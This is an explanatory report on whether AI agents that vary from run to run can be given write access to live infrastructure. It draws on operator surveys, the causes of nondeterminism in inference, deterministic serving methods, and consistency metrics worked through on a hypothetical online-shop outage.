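# Trusting non-deterministic AI agents in critical infrastructure operations

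## AI agents in infrastructure operations and the question of write access

Companies that run cloud services, telephone networks, data centres and power plants have begun to use AI agents to diagnose system failures, and some let the agent make the repair. An *agent* is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search through error logs, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it has an answer or gives up. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, and its *trajectory* is the ordered record of its tool calls and their results.

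An AI agent given the same fault and instructions twice can take different steps because of how language models generate text and how computers run them, and it occasionally reaches different conclusions. Operators' older automation takes the same steps every time, and their testing and approval processes assume this. An operator who wants an agent to do more than give advice has to evaluate behavior that varies and decide how much evidence is enough to let the agent change a live system.

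### From alert to repair

Google's *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, gives a fairly full account of AI Operator, an agent that responds first to alerts from the company's live systems. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large services running.) An incident starts when monitoring software raises an alert, say because too many requests to a service are failing. AI Operator then begins several investigations in parallel. It reads logs, looks at the state of running programs and inspects the jobs on which the failing one depends. It forms hypotheses from the results and tests them. Engineers call this stage *root cause analysis*, which means tracing an observed failure to the component and fault that produced it. The analysis is necessary because the component that triggers the alert often has no fault of its own and is failing only because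 something it depends on has failed.

After diagnosing the problem, AI Operator selects a mitigation, which is a change that stops the harm even if the permanent fix comes later. It might move traffic away from a faulty site or restore the previous version of a program. In critical operations, a human engineer must approve the change first, but the agent goes ahead alone for minor incidents. Either way, it hands the change to separate software, which checks it and carries it out. The agent then waits for a set period and, if the alert has not cleared, investigates again and forms a new plan. If it cannot find the cause, or the case lies outside its permitted limits, it passes the incident to a human along with everything it has found.

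Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they give no rate of correct diagnoses, and they are describing their own employer's system. They also report that Google ran controlled comparisons of a tool that gives the engineer on duty a single machine-written hypothesis about the cause, and the average time to mitigate an incident fell by 10%. A company can therefore benefit from software that cannot change anything, so the case for granting write access has to rest on the additional benefit it would bring.

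Infrastructure teams have long used automation. A *runbook* is a step-by-step guide that engineers follow during an incident, and a script is roughly a runbook that a computer executes. For example, a script that restarts a web server whenever more than 5% of its requests fail will do so even when the fault lies elsewhere. An engineer can read the script, test each case it distinguishes, and know in advance what it will do. But it can only handle faults that somebody foresaw. Jim Frey, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* that the rules in earlier tools were fairly static and people had to change them by hand, whereas an agent can gather data and come to its own conclusion about what to do.

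Chandra Mukhyala, an analyst at Gartner, draws the same contrast and warns that because agents reason non-deterministically, a local error can affect a company's entire infrastructure within seconds. A bad script spreads just as fast, but the new problem with agents is that nobody can read one beforehand and say which change it will make.

### Reading, writing and physical equipment

During an investigation, an agent mostly reads logs, measurements and settings without changing them. *Write access* is permission to change the state of a production system, the live system customers depend on, for example by restarting a service or altering a configuration. Google separates reading from writing in its own tools. AI Alert, a companion to AI Operator, can only read. It spends about two minutes collecting facts around a new alert and attaches them, with links to the source data, for the engineer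 who picks it up. A mistake by AI Alert wastes some of that engineer's time, but a mistaken action by AI Operator can bring down a working service.

Critical infrastructure here means cloud platforms, telecoms networks, data centres, and power, water and nuclear plants. Cloud platforms and telecoms networks run mainly on *information technology* (IT), which stores, processes and moves data. Power, water and nuclear plants depend on *operational technology* (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. The same company can use both. A data centre houses IT, but its cooling plant runs on OT. A power company also has office servers, and an agent that restarts its billing system is doing the same work as an agent at a bank.

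A write in OT may change a setpoint, the target value for something like a temperature or a pressure. A bad setpoint could push equipment past its safe limits, or change a process too quickly and trigger an unplanned shutdown, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). The article reports a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the deployments already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, most of them through a cloud connection. For another 26%, respondents were unsure whether the system could write. The AI platform, the cloud host and the maker of the control equipment are typically separate parties, and none of them documents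 whether the combination can send a command. Operators therefore have to inspect a system to establish that it is read-only, and many have not done so.

### How far operators have gone

IT teams already commonly use agents to diagnose problems. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* that 62% of them frequently rely on agents to work out why a system broke, and 56% cannot measure the quality of what the agents produce. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 18% of respondents frequently rely on diagnoses whose quality they cannot measure. Most said that agents had made them faster at spotting problems, but 14% said that recovery had become slower.

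In May 2026 Bob Laliberte of theCUBE Research asked 330 IT professionals how they use AI in decisions about networks, and TechTarget published the results. Autonomous actions accounted for 28.5% of answers. Another 60% chose recommendations with automation that a person triggers, 10% chose recommendations alone, and 1.2% used AI only for alerts. Laliberte's earlier surveys had usually found about 20% on alerts, 60% on recommendations and 20% on autonomous action. Alerts-only use has therefore fallen by nearly 19 points, while recommendations have gained about ten and autonomous action eight or nine. Asked for the biggest barrier to autonomous action, 59.7% picked an answer that combined trust with the time needed to validate the technology and become comfortable with it. It is unclear from that answer whether they had tested agents and been dissatisfied or had not yet tested them. The survey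 covers only networking, and it doesn't show which actions the AI takes or how often they are right.

Ivanti, a vendor of IT management software, surveyed 1,500 IT professionals in six countries. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026) reports that 47% said AI restarts services or processes on its own and 46% said it applies patches or fixes, but 55% would never rely on AI without human review in a high-severity incident. The 47% figure counts people who report the practice, so it doesn't show whether AI restarts one unimportant service at each company or hundreds. It also doesn't separate language-model agents from simpler kinds of AI.

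There is weak evidence that organisations are becoming more cautious about letting AI agents make changes without human review. In August 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes go into production without human review, and 24% were building towards it. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares the combined 56% with 75% in July. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%. Some of this shift may come from sampling, because company policy rarely changes that fast and the two samples were separate and self-selected. However, Plumb rightly points out that the drop also appears among purchasing decision-makers alone, so the mix of respondents does not explain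 all of it.

Vendors' figures on trust seem to contradict one another. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) reports that 80% of operators are comfortable with high or full autonomy on production networks, but it is a preview that does not set out its method, and Cisco sells tools for this purpose. Riverbed, also a vendor, found that nine in ten companies want autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% are reluctant to let AI make an operational decision without human approval, as reported by Kobie (2026) in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) gives the same two percentages and adds that 51% lack enough oversight of how their agents perform. Part of the conflict lies in the wording. Cisco also writes that its 1,396 respondents were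 unanimous in wanting approval gates and override mechanisms, and respondents can describe a system as "high autonomy" while still wanting a human to approve its actions.

Measurements of network autonomy in telecoms are doubtful. TM Forum, an industry association, rates networks on a six-level scale from manual to fully autonomous operation. In its March 2026 report, 21% of 125 respondents from 80 companies put their company at Level 3 or above, compared with 19% a year earlier. The sample is too small for a two-point difference to be evidence of change. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that TM Forum considers its own rating tool too subjective, and that a study by the consultancy Accenture placed 79% of telecoms companies at Level 0 or 1.

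Data centre operators distinguish between read and write access more clearly than any other group in these surveys. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked 613 operators in April and May which operational decisions they would allow an adequately trained AI to make. Of these, 71% would let it analyse sensor data and alarms. Only 31% would let it control equipment, for example by adjusting cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. Respondents answered whether or not they had such a system, and the question did not specify the type of AI.

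Reported adoption of agentic AI among utilities is high, but the broadest figures don't measure its use in plant control. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that 27% of energy and utility companies had fully integrated agentic AI across the organisation, and that about a quarter of the AI projects they had funded in the past year aimed at full autonomy. That survey covered every business use, including summarising documents, so a power company could count as a heavy user of agents without using any in plant control. A narrower survey by Takepoint Research, sponsored by security vendors, covered only cybersecurity for operational technology (OT). Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports its results: 5.0% of respondents had agentic AI in production, and 16.2% were running a pilot or proof of concept. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which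 AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation.

All these figures are self-reported, and many come from vendors. They indicate what operators permit agents to do. Whether a particular agent should have that permission depends on what it does in its runs.

### One incident, five runs

In a hypothetical online shop, when a customer pays, the payment service asks the order service to mark the order as paid, and the order service writes this to its database. The order database then becomes read-only, so it still answers queries but rejects every change. The order service can no longer record payments, so it returns failures to the payment service, which returns errors to customers. The alert names the payment service, although the fault is in the order database.

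The shop's operator gives the alert to one agent five times, with the same instructions and read-only access. The agent has four tools, which search logs, query measurements such as error rates, show which services depend on which, and check a database's status.

| Run | Tool calls, in order | Proposed repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Log search (payment service), dependency map, database status | Restore write mode on the order database |
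| 2 | Dependency map, database status, log search (payment service) | Restore write mode on the order database |
| 3 | Error rates, dependency map, log search (order service), database status | Restore write mode on the order database |
| 4 | Log search (payment service), log search (order service) | Restore write mode on the order database |
| 5 | Log search (payment service), error rates | Restart the payment service |

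In runs 1 and 2, the agent uses the same three tools in a different order. In run 4, it never checks the database and infers its condition from the failed writes in the order service's log. In run 5, it looks only at the payment service. The restart in that run would leave the database unchanged, so the errors would return. The restart might also cut off payments in progress.

A single command would restore write mode and end the outage. The same command would be a mistake if an engineer had frozen the database on purpose, for instance while moving its data to another machine. Before giving the agent write access, the operator has to work out whether the differences between these five runs matter and what would justify letting the agent carry out its own proposal.

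## Why the same agent produces different runs

The five runs on the online shop's alert all started from the same instructions. Runs like these can differ because the model picks its words partly at random, computers round numbers, tools return different results from one minute to the next, or somebody has changed the model or its prompt. An operator can remove some of this variation, but doing so usually makes the system slower.

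### Random sampling and temperature

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called *sampling*. The model then repeats the calculation with the new token added to the text. Tool calls are also text, so sampling affects which tool an agent calls and what it searches for.

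The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score by the temperature before it calculates the probabilities, so a token with score z at temperature T has a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose the agent is about to name the service whose logs it will search. "Order" scores one point more than "payment", and no other token has a realistic chance. The software picks "order" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, it skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

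An agent running on most hosted models can behave differently even at temperature zero, because the model's token scores can change between runs. Cohere's *Temperature*, a documentation page from a company that sells language models, incorrectly states that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output".

Operators of several recent models can't set the temperature to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject any request with a non-default temperature, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message according to which the model accepts only the default of 1. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* states that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts a temperature setting for Opus 4.7 but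 ignores it, so an operator who requests zero gets a normal answer and has no reason to suspect a problem.

Some models let a developer force a call to a particular tool, which would make every investigation start with the same step. Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't allow this, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, so an operator who wants the agent to start with the dependency map has to ask for it in the prompt.

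### Rounding and server load

Language models calculate with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of the rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example with 0.1 and 10^20, which is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

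- (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0
- 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

Writing 0.1 + 10^20 exactly takes 22 digits, but the computer keeps about 16, so it rounds the 0.1 away. Subtracting 10^20 then leaves zero. If the computer cancels the two large numbers before adding 0.1, it keeps the 0.1. The lab also took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

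A model's scores come from an enormous number of such additions, and their order depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sum four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two processors. If the request is alone, the chip splits the work to keep both processors busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor already has enough to do, so a single processor adds a + b + c + d from left to right. This change in order changes the rounding, even though the user sent the same request.

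Thinking Machines Lab concludes that hosted models vary at temperature zero mainly because the load on the server changes. A user cannot see or control this load, which depends on how many other people are sending requests. Another common explanation is that a graphics chip's processors finish in an unpredictable order and their results are added in that order. The lab found evidence against this explanation when it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result each time.

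The rounding differences are tiny, so the same token usually still has the highest score. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

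The lab fixed this by rewriting the programs that run on the chip so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Engineers call such programs *batch-invariant*. With them, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the deterministic version, which the lab then cut to 42 seconds.

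### Deterministic inference in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for *inference* (running a trained model to produce output), now have deterministic modes that build on this remedy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's mode.

These modes work for some models and not for others. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four deterministic configurations of the two programs, varying factors such as batch size and how much earlier work the server reused. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four reproduced every score exactly. On Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. A difference in the last bit of a score counted as a mismatch, even if the model went on to write the same token. The team's own server, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and the team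 backs this with machine-checked proofs. The guarantee covers a single graphics chip with a fixed model and configuration, so the output may change after a hardware upgrade.

Determinism still slows generation considerably. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut a server's text output by up to 74%. In one measurement, it lengthened a single generation step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Their alternative, CoRun, keeps the fast ordinary programs but fixes the batch size. It processes each prompt separately, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries. With CoRun, the same step took 32.6 milliseconds. When a server has few requests, most of the batch is padding, and CoRun's speed advantage can disappear.

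One deterministic request can also slow down everyone else's. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured 931 tokens per second from SGLang with 11 ordinary requests, and about 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer. Their method generates all text at full speed, then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks and discards whatever doesn't match only for the requests that need determinism. This would suit an operator who wants exact repetition only when testing an agent or investigating a failure. However, when Zhao and colleagues tried the method on one model, it discarded 45% of the tokens generated.

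All of these methods require control of the server, so a company can adopt them if it runs an open model on its own machines. A company that rents a model over the internet depends on what the provider offers. Gond and colleagues suggest that the loss of speed may explain why people use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification.

### Changing tool results and changing models

Even on a deterministic server, an agent repeats a run only if it receives the same information. A log search at 10:02 returns lines that did not exist at 10:01, and a database query may time out once and succeed the next time. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that small differences in tool results can send runs in different directions even when the model's choices are deterministic. These differences are almost unavoidable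 during a live incident, because engineers and other software are working on the same system while the agent investigates.

The model can change too. In 2025 Anthropic lowered the default top_p setting for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99, according to its *Release Notes*. This setting limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to the chosen value. Agents that relied on the default therefore began to draw from a slightly smaller set of tokens, although their operators had changed nothing. Anthropic announced the change and explained how to reverse it, but a provider can also update a model without telling anyone, and a company that sells a ready-made agent can rewrite its hidden instructions.

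Even deliberate upgrades can have side effects. Moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 takes one line of code, but Opus 5 reasons in text before it answers by default, while Opus 4.8 does so only on request. Anthropic tells developers to rerun their own tests before choosing how much effort the new model should spend. It also offers a setting that automatically passes refused requests to another model, so a single run may contain the work of two models.

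Sampling and rounding make runs vary around the same typical behaviour. Changing the model or prompt shifts that typical behaviour, so earlier test results may no longer apply to the agent.

### How a small difference grows

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so one different token tends to lead to others. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and again on a busy server, then compared the 512-token answers. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. In most of the others, almost none of the tokens after the first mismatch were the same.

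A different word can lead an agent to different evidence. Runs 4 and 5 in the online shop both began with the payment service's log. For the second tool call, the agent chose the order service's log in run 4 and error rates in run 5, and only run 4 reached the right repair. The model may have been almost equally likely to make either call, but each gave it different facts to reason from.

Longer runs are more likely to diverge. If two runs had a 2% chance of diverging at each step, independently of the other steps, 45% of pairs would have diverged within 30 steps. Runs that diverge can also converge again. Runs 1, 2 and 3 took different routes, but all checked the database and proposed the same repair.

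### Error, unpredictability and rewording

Non-determinism is different from error, though the two are easy to confuse. Qin and colleagues note that a server that answered every request with zeros would be perfectly deterministic. An agent that always restarted the payment service would also be consistent, but it would never fix the shop's database. Another agent could vary its steps a good deal and still be right every time.

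Unpredictability is also different from non-determinism. Nobody can predict a single roll of a die, but the long-run frequencies are well known, and repeated runs can give an operator the same kind of knowledge about an agent. A deterministic agent facing an untested fault is unpredictable in practice, because the operator doesn't know what it will do even though it would do the same thing every time.

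A deterministic agent always gives the same answer to the same text, but its answer can change when the text is reworded. It could correctly diagnose a database fault every time the alert reads "payment error rate above 5%", yet blame the payment service every time it reads "customers cannot pay". Running the first alert 1,000 times would not reveal the error on the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores consistency between repeated runs separately from robustness to paraphrase, which operators can measure by rewording the task.

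### The argument from non-determinism to unsafety

Some people hold that a non-deterministic agent should never have write access. Their argument can be put like this:

1. Given the same fault twice, the agent may take different actions.
2. If it may take different actions, no test can establish what it will do in production.
3. It is unsafe to give write access to a system if no test can establish what it will do.
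4. It is therefore unsafe to give the agent write access.

Premise 1 is true of nearly any agent that runs on a hosted model, but "different actions" includes differences in what the agent reads, which change nothing in production. Four of the five runs in the shop differed in this way but would have sent the same command to the database. The operator needs to measure how often the proposed *changes* differ.

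Premise 2 is too strong. A test can't show what the next run will do, but repeated tests can show roughly how often the agent proposes a harmful change. A deterministic agent would also face untested input in production, because the next real incident will have its own logs, timing and wording. Even if a language model always gave the same output for the same input, engineers couldn't read it beforehand as they would a script.

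Premise 3 leaves out what the agent can do. If conventional software limits the agent to restarting one of ten identical web servers, the operator can accept not knowing which one it will pick. The operator could not accept the same uncertainty if the agent could delete the order database.

There are good reasons to want determinism. Rabanser and colleagues observe that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond deterministically, and that varying sequences of actions make compliance audits harder. Test results are also easier to interpret when they repeat. If a deterministic agent passes a test but fails it after an update, the update caused the failure. With a non-deterministic agent, the failure may be due to chance, which can have a large effect on results. Zhao and colleagues cite research by Atıl and colleagues, who ran hosted models repeatedly with supposedly deterministic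 settings and found that the best and worst scores obtainable from those runs differed by up to 70%.

The practical problem I'd expect engineers to feel most is reproducing failures.

Suppose an agent proposes a harmful command in one run out of 50. An engineer rewrites the prompt, reruns the incident 50 times and sees no failure. The old prompt also had a 36% chance of producing no failures in 50 runs, so the engineer still doesn't know whether the rewrite worked. With a deterministic agent and recorded tool results, the engineer could reproduce the failure and test the new prompt on that case with one more run. An auditor can see from a saved trajectory what the agent did, but not whether a different prompt would have prevented it.

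Human operators vary too, as defenders of agents point out. Two engineers who get the same alert may open different logs and try different repairs, and companies give them both write access. So companies don't demand determinism from everyone who can change a system, but finding out whether agents vary as little as engineers would take a comparison of both on the same incidents. Engineers also work on one incident at a time and can explain themselves to a colleague before they act, whereas a company may run hundreds of copies of one agent, all with the same weaknesses and all able to act within seconds.

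Variation between runs matters little if every action an agent is permitted to take is harmless in every situation, but few useful repairs are that harmless. For example, an operator who permits an agent to restore a database to write mode is relying on the agent to distinguish, in nearly every run, a faulty database from one that an engineer has frozen on purpose.

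## Measuring whether different paths reach the same outcome

Four of the five runs in the online shop proposed the same repair, but no two made the same tool calls in the same order. The agent looks fairly consistent if the operator compares repairs, but very inconsistent if they compare steps. Researchers have published measures for both comparisons.

### What two runs can have in common

An operator can compare two runs in at least seven respects:

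- whether each run succeeded or failed
- the final state of the system, such as which services are running and what the databases contain
- the set of actions, meaning which tools the agent called and how often
- the order of those actions
- the arguments, which are the values the agent passed to each tool, such as the name of the service whose logs it searched
- the cost in time, money and computation
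- the wording of the agent's report

Runs 1 and 2 agree on the first three and differ on the fourth. The shop's agent has read-only access, so "final state" here means the state its proposed repair would produce. Runs 4 and 5 start with an identical call but end with different repairs.

An operator deciding on an agent's write access mainly needs to know the final state of the system and what happens on the way to it. Two paths are *equivalent* if they leave the system in the same acceptable state with acceptable side effects. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, checks only the final state, by comparing the database at the end of a run with the correct one.

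A check of the final state can miss a harmful side effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller already knows the booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so the database ends up correct, but an impostor who guessed a reference could have changed the booking the same way. In the shop, a run that restarted the order service before restoring write mode might cut off payments temporarily and still leave the system in the same final state as run 1.

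The operator therefore has to write down what counts as acceptable before testing. For the shop, the conditions might be that new orders are saved, no payment is lost and no other setting has changed. Two runs can both succeed without being equivalent. One might restore write mode while the other switches the shop to a standby copy of the database. Both would end the outage, but engineers would then have different systems to maintain.

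Investigation time matters during an incident because a slow investigation prolongs the outage. Two reports can give the same diagnosis in different words, and the difference in wording matters only when a person reads the report before approving the repair.

### Outcome consistency

To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and take p, the share of runs that succeed. They then average over all tasks:

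outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An earlier preprint stated the calculation wrongly, so the 2026 conference version is the one to reuse.

The shop's agent succeeded in four runs out of five, so p is 0.8 and its score is 0.6², or 0.36. With three successes it would score 0.04. With five or none it would score 1, because an agent that always succeeds or always fails is perfectly consistent.

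Consistency is still worth measuring separately from success. Suppose two agents are tested on ten kinds of fault, and each repairs 60% of the faults overall. The first always repairs six kinds and never the other four, so it scores 1 for consistency. The second repairs every kind 60% of the time and scores 0.04. An operator could assign the first agent the six kinds it can repair, but couldn't depend on the second for any kind.

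In practice, average consistency can come mostly from repeated failure. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed results from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times with real software. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three runs to compare, the model succeeded every time in 12.5%, failed every time in 65.0%, and had mixed results in 22.5%. The formula gives an outcome consistency of about 0.80 for these results, mostly because of the repeated failures. Among the combinations with at least one success, 64% also had a failure. The operator should therefore report the success rate next to the consistency score. Some benchmarks also report how often an agent succeeds on all k runs, and an agent that always fails scores zero on this measure.

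Agents look more consistent than they are when they are tested on only a few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly, and its score would average 0.2 over many five-run tests. An agent with an 80% chance should score 0.36 but would average about 0.49. Two agents' scores are comparable only if both agents had the same number of runs.

### Trajectory consistency

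Rabanser and colleagues measure trajectory consistency in two ways. In both, they compare every pair of runs of a task, average the differences and subtract the average from 1.

The first compares the mix of tools. For each run, they work out what proportion of the calls went to each tool, then calculate the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two sets of proportions. If p and q are the proportions in the two runs and m is their average, the divergence is

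JSD = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)]

H is *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the calls are spread over the tools. It is the sum of each proportion times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. The divergence is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no tool in common.

In run 4, both calls were log searches, so its entropy is 0. In run 5, half the calls were log searches and half were error-rate queries, so its entropy is 1. The average mix is three quarters log searches and one quarter error-rate queries, with an entropy of 0.81. The divergence is that entropy minus the average of the two runs' entropies, or 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, so the two runs score 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 for consistency.

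The second measure compares the order of the calls by *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. The score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence, so it falls between 0 and 1. Runs 1 and 2 used the same three tools, but the log search came first in run 1 and last in run 2. Moving it from the front to the end takes one deletion and one insertion, so the runs score 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 on order but 1 on the mix of tools. Two runs of these tools that differed only by a swap of the first two calls would get the same scores as runs 1 and 2.

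| | Runs 1 and 2 | Runs 1 and 4 | Runs 4 and 5 | All ten pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same proposed repair? | Yes | Yes | No | 6 of 10 |
| Mix of tools | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Order of tools | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

As a pair, runs 4 and 5 score higher on both measures than runs 1 and 4. But runs 1 and 4 would have sent the same command to the database, while run 5 would have restarted the wrong service. An operator who ranked pairs of runs by their paths would therefore worry about runs 1 and 4 instead of runs 4 and 5.

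To score how consistent resource use is across runs, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, average the results over the resources, and raise e to the negative of that average. They count only successful runs, because a failed run may use few resources because the agent stopped before finishing the task. The shop's four successful runs took 3, 3, 4 and 2 tool calls. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the score for tool calls is e^(−0.24), or 0.79.

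### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, calculations or reading files, and it accepts only exact answers. From τ-bench they used the airline tasks, in which the agent changes bookings or issues refunds while talking to a simulated customer. They kept 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

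Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model supported it. The team then changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways that imitated hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. Test software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls, with a 20% probability per call. In another test, it renamed data fields and changed date formats. The team scored robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. They also asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task.

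One reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the quality of confidence ratings. Over two years, it improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, including the newest. The agents chose a similar mix of tools from run to run but varied the order much more, as in the shop. The team interprets this as a weakness in planning, but part of the gap comes from the measures. Order is harder to match because two runs with the same order of calls must also have the same mix, while runs with the same mix can differ in order. The two measures also use different scales, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

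Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Consistent failure could also explain some of this, since a weak model that fails the same tasks every time scores high on outcome consistency. The team gives that explanation for a similar result on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder questions. Larger models did better on calibration, robustness and safety. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

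Injected faults and changed formats made little difference to most models. Rewording the task had a larger effect, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may begin a completely different search. The good results on faults are weak evidence of how agents would perform during an outage, when many of their tools may be failing. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. If it ran that way, only about one fault in ten reached the agent, which amounts to 2% of all calls.

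Confidence ratings could help an operator if they were accurate. An agent is well *calibrated* if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It also needs *discrimination*, which means giving higher ratings to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that rated every diagnosis at 70% and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings wouldn't help anyone decide which diagnoses to check. Calibration has improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. On τ-bench, however, all the agents were still badly overconfident, and most agents' ratings were no better than chance for telling correct runs from incorrect ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The τ-bench results are more relevant to write access because it is the benchmark in which agents change records.

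The team also had GPT-4o check the τ-bench trajectories for broken rules. This check can reveal side effects that don't appear in the final database. The newest models broke the fewest rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

None of these tasks involves diagnosing a fault in a running system, so the study gives no consistency figure for infrastructure agents. The team used one agent program per benchmark and says that a different program could give very different results. Testing at temperature zero may also overstate the consistency of the models that allow it, because a company might run them at a higher setting to get better answers. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o judging correctly. Even so, an operator has good reason to run an agent several times on each of its own incidents and not to assume that a more accurate model will also be more consistent.

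### Whether similar paths go with better results

If successful runs tended to follow similar paths, an operator could treat dissimilar paths as a warning sign when nobody yet knows the right diagnosis. Yagubyan (2026) tested this in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by running each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, for 1,140 runs in total. The tasks included finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. All ten tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models, which ran at temperature 1.

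Yagubyan measures tool order with the same edit distance as above, and runs averaged 0.87. Arguments were less consistent, at 0.69. Yagubyan compares two calls by dividing the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values across both. For example, if two log searches name the same service but one covers ten minutes and the other fifteen, they share one value out of three and score 1/3. The final reports matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a test that checks an agent's text against a stored answer would fail almost every run.

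Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52 and made the order of tools less consistent. An operator may improve consistency more by writing a more specific task than by changing the model.

Yagubyan then divided the model-task combinations into those with high and low tool-order similarity. In the high-similarity group, 90.2% of runs were completed correctly, compared with 61.2% in the low-similarity group. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness.

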